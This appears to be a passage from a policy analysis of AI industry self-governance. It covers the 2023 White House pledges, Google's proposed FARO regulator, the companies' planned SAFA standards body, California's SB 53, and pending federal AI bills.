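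The Forum, the first version of SynthID and the extension of the bug bounty to generative AI all came after the pledge. Of the three, the Forum is the most likely to have resulted from it, because it closely matches one of the commitments and the companies announced it five days later. But four competitors are unlikely to have agreed on a new organisation in five days, so they were probably already discussing it. SynthID came from a plan that Google had made public before the pledge.

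The scores can't show whether the pledge changed the companies' behavior, because nobody scored them before it. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already suited the commitments better. Comparing signatories with other companies doesn't help much either. xAI never made the White House commitments and got an F in the 2026 index, but it differs from Google in so many other ways that the lack of a pledge may not explain the grade.

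Companies have also had other reasons to behave well since 2023, including the Seoul commitments, European law and the fear of lawsuits. Before Google held back Gemini 4 Argon, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend a model on national security grounds, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. That order probably influenced Google's decision more than its 2023 promise did.

The pledges gave critics a published standard for judging companies. Reporters quoted the White House text when writing about Google in April 2025, and Google published a model card a week after Fortune's article. But Google had already said it would publish one, so the criticism may have changed only the timing, if anything. A better test of the pledges' effect would be to apply the same 30 items to what each company had published before July 2023, which would show which practices were new.

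## Can industry self-governance replace binding rules?

Industry self-governance can produce technical standards quickly, but it can't replace binding rules unless somebody outside the companies can check their work and act on a breach. Google accepted much of this in June 2026, when it proposed a regulator that AI companies would pay for and a federal agency would oversee. By September, after a similar White House plan had stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body with no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

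### What each side argues

The Biden administration saw the 2023 pledges as a bridge to legislation, and the companies intended them to last only until regulation covered the same issues. More than three years later, Congress still hasn't passed such a law, but some states have. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compared frontier laws in California and New York with an Illinois bill then awaiting signature. By August 2026, three states had enacted such laws, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The pledges may have had little to do with these state laws.

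Walker's main argument for industry standards is speed. On the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), he discussed why Google wanted a private body to set them. He said a rule in a statute can stay fixed for years, whereas models advance every few months. An industry-funded body could also pay computer scientists market salaries.

Walker is right about the technical details, since a list of tests and dangerous capabilities written into a 2023 statute would be badly out of date by now. But this only shows that the tests should be easy to change. A legislature can make testing compulsory and let a specialist body decide how to do it.

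Critics suspect that self-governance is a way to delay or shape the law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, described leaving regulation to the companies as "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The FTC's abandoned request for an online privacy law gives this suspicion some support, but the pledges didn't stop the states from legislating. The evidence that companies shape laws by lobbying is stronger, and they can lobby without making any pledge. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

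David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who still advises Trump, worries about the harm regulation can do. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue *regulatory capture*, in which regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. When a strong Chinese model appeared in July 2026, he blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

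Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have a related concern. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder. Rules that apply only to the few most capable models would spare most startups. They would help open-model developers less, because open models may eventually cross any capability threshold, and a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

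Regulatory capture is a serious objection to new regulation, but an even stronger objection to letting the largest companies write the standards themselves. Not passing new regulation hasn't kept the government out of AI either. US export controls, not a frontier safety law, made Anthropic suspend its best models in June 2026, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. Companies therefore have good reason to prefer a regulator with published rules.

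### Google's position from 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Walker published seven principles for AI regulation on Google's blog. Among other things, he wanted lawmakers to regulate what AI systems produce rather than how developers build them, to fill gaps in existing law, and to rely on existing agencies, with NIST at the center. Google had taken largely the same position in 2023.

That summer Google opposed SB 1047, a California bill that went well beyond the White House pledges. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued violators. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

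In its March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Google asked the administration to support *pre-emption* of state laws affecting frontier models, meaning that federal law would displace them. Google argued that a single national framework would protect both security and innovation. A single framework would be simpler than fifty, but Congress had not passed a frontier law to replace the state ones, so pre-emption then would have left the country relying mostly on pledges.

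In July 2025 Walker announced that Google would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but warned that the code and the EU's AI Act risked slowing AI development in Europe. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which is binding. The Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This arrangement addresses much of Walker's argument about speed, because experts can revise the code while the legal duty stays in place.

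By 2026 Google was presenting itself as a supporter of state regulation. In its white paper of 25 June 2026, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, the company wrote that it had "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks", along with transparency and incident reporting. It didn't name the laws or explain when it had supported them. The timing matters because companies often begin to support a law after legislators have weakened it. Google still wanted the federal government to lead on national security.

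These positions are more consistent than they look. Google can support a law that makes companies publish and follow their own safety policies, oppose one that imposes much heavier legal duties, and still want a federal law eventually. Its view of which institutions should oversee AI has changed more. Google now wants one specialist body for frontier models and existing law for everything else, which fills the gap that its 2023 hub-and-spoke plan left for general-purpose models.

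### The regulator that Google proposed

Google calls its proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. It would work as follows:

1. **Membership.** A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first, this could mean a model whose training took 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. NIST or FARO would then replace this threshold with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.
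2. **Control.** Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on the board. A federal agency, such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would supervise FARO and hold an "ultimate veto".
3. **Published frameworks.** Each company would publish and follow a frontier AI framework, setting out its risk thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, plans for serious incidents and internal oversight.
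4. **Attestation.** Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the company would formally tell FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
5. **Annual audits.** Independent auditors would check whether the company had followed its framework. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditors finished their report, which would go to FARO in confidence.

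These audits are "procedural", so a company whose framework sets a weak threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities can pass by following it. ARI would hold every company's framework to minimum federal standards. Google would eventually do something similar. Once FARO had adopted technical standards, companies "could be required" to undergo audits of the models themselves, though Google gives no date for this.

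Google is also unclear about how much of the scheme would be compulsory. Its white paper says FARO is modelled on private bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members". But Walker's (2026) post introducing the paper, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, refers to "independent, voluntary audits". The two would be consistent if audits started as voluntary and became compulsory later, which fits the paper's remark that companies "could" hire auditors while there are no national standards. Yet neither document explains what would trigger the change, and the paper lists no fines or other penalties for a company that refuses an audit or makes a false attestation.

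Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a more demanding version on 14 July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the proposed body could slow the industry if needed. This plan is stronger than FARO's opening phase because it would check the model as well as the company's paperwork.

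Both plans borrow from FINRA, which brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Google's other examples support self-regulation less than it suggests. Congress created one of them, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, in 2002 after the accounting profession's own oversight had failed to prevent scandals such as Enron. Another, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, relied on voluntary standards for decades, until the 2003 blackout led Congress to make them mandatory. Industry expertise remained useful in both cases after Congress stepped in.

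Kevin Frazier, the host of the Lawfare interview, asked Walker whether FARO might be another attempt by big technology companies to keep out competitors. Walker called this "the right set of questions" and said FARO's designers should learn from existing bodies about boards and incentives. He then returned to the need for cutting-edge experts and standards that keep pace with the technology. That is a good answer to the charge that a regulator would be slow or ignorant, but it doesn't really address capture, since an expert who understands a model can still favour the company that built it.

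*Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) proposes more concrete protections: a board with a majority of public-interest members, funding required by law and administered independently, public summaries of audit findings, and limits on officials moving between FARO and the companies. Gondwe also objects to Google's wish to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator with that mandate might find it hard to delay a model just because the evidence of its safety was incomplete.

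Google's plan could accommodate most of these changes. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, whereas Google promises only a "combination" of the two. The Council's writers go further on funding, arguing that no AI company's money should pay for defining what counts as safe. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies could still pay for shared testing equipment.

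Gondwe's broader complaint is that Google wants a new institution for weapons and cyberattacks but would leave everyday harms to existing law. His example is a local newsroom that loses readers to AI summaries without anyone clearly copying an article. FARO would not help that newsroom, but it seems reasonable to give a specialist security body a narrow job. Google also does ask for some new laws on everyday AI, including one that would require generative AI services to use "watermarks like SynthID", Google's own tool. This would make a 2023 promise binding, but it also shows how a company can favour its own technology while asking for regulation.

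### The body without government oversight

The Trump administration considered a plan much like Google's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, which called for an independent regulator reporting to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. But a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to The Information's report of 24 September, as relayed by Stan. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

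*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's fuller Chinese-language account of The Information's report, attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. The plan therefore looks more like a fallback than an escape from regulation, although the companies would also benefit from having their own standards in place before Congress acts.

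The three companies tentatively call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before deployment, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The last function could be valuable because vague wording is one of the main reasons it is hard to prove that a company broke its 2023 pledge.

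The working group hasn't settled whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models. It hasn't settled the membership rules either. Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The group discussed candidates for leading roles, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluator METR, but hadn't approached everyone on its list.

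Stan also notes that SAFA's enforcement powers remain unspecified. Private bodies can enforce rules by contract, for instance by fining or expelling members, but a company that dislikes a rule can usually leave. FINRA is much harder to leave because most US brokers must belong to it to do business with the public. SAFA could gain similar power if governments, insurers or large customers refused to use models without its approval, but no report describes such an arrangement.

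SAFA has critics on both sides. Some people in the industry fear it will shut open-model developers out of writing the standards. Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, who represented Meta at the White House in 2023, has also criticised it. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

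The three companies have publicly acknowledged at least part of the plan. OpenAI said in mid-September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December, though The Information's sources had expected one by the end of the year or early in 2027.

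### One safety report under five arrangements

The table compares who would make a company report on the safety of a powerful new model it releases to the public, who would check, and what would happen if the company failed to report.

| Arrangement | Who writes the duty | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge, 2023 | The companies and the White House | No appointed checker; outsiders can see a missing report | Bad publicity; possibly an FTC deception case |
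| Frontier Model Forum | No known duty to report on each release; the Forum writes guidance | No known check | No public penalty |
| FARO (proposed) | FARO, under a federal veto; at first, each company's own framework | The company attests; an auditor checks procedures yearly | Binding rules, but no stated penalty |
| SAFA (reported plan) | SAFA, without government oversight | Probably auditors that SAFA certifies | Not settled |
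| California's SB 53 | The state legislature | The state; no compulsory outside audit | A lawsuit by the attorney general and up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Had the law applied in March 2025, Google would have had to publish its report for Gemini 2.5 Pro by the day of release, instead of three weeks later. The law exempts models that a developer shares mainly for evaluation. Google might have claimed this exemption because the model was labeled "experimental", but the argument would have been weak because anyone could use the model.

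SB 53 has gaps too. A million-dollar penalty is trivial for Google, so a public lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent. Like FARO in its early years, the law lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then holds the developer to it. It clearly improves on the pledge by adding a deadline and an enforcer, but it doesn't ensure that the tests described in the report are any good.

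### What legislators want to add

California is now trying to fill these gaps. Newsom has signed one law that creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. On 18 November 2026 his administration recommended going much further. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would still have to turn these recommendations into law.

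Members of Congress have their own proposals. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill came from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would also protect whistleblowers and suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

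Pre-emption would be easier to justify alongside duties like these than it was in March 2025, when Google asked for it without a federal law to replace state laws. Its drawbacks would depend on the final text. A federal law that required audits but blocked California's shutdown power would strengthen the checks on companies in most states and could leave California with weaker emergency powers than its government now wants.
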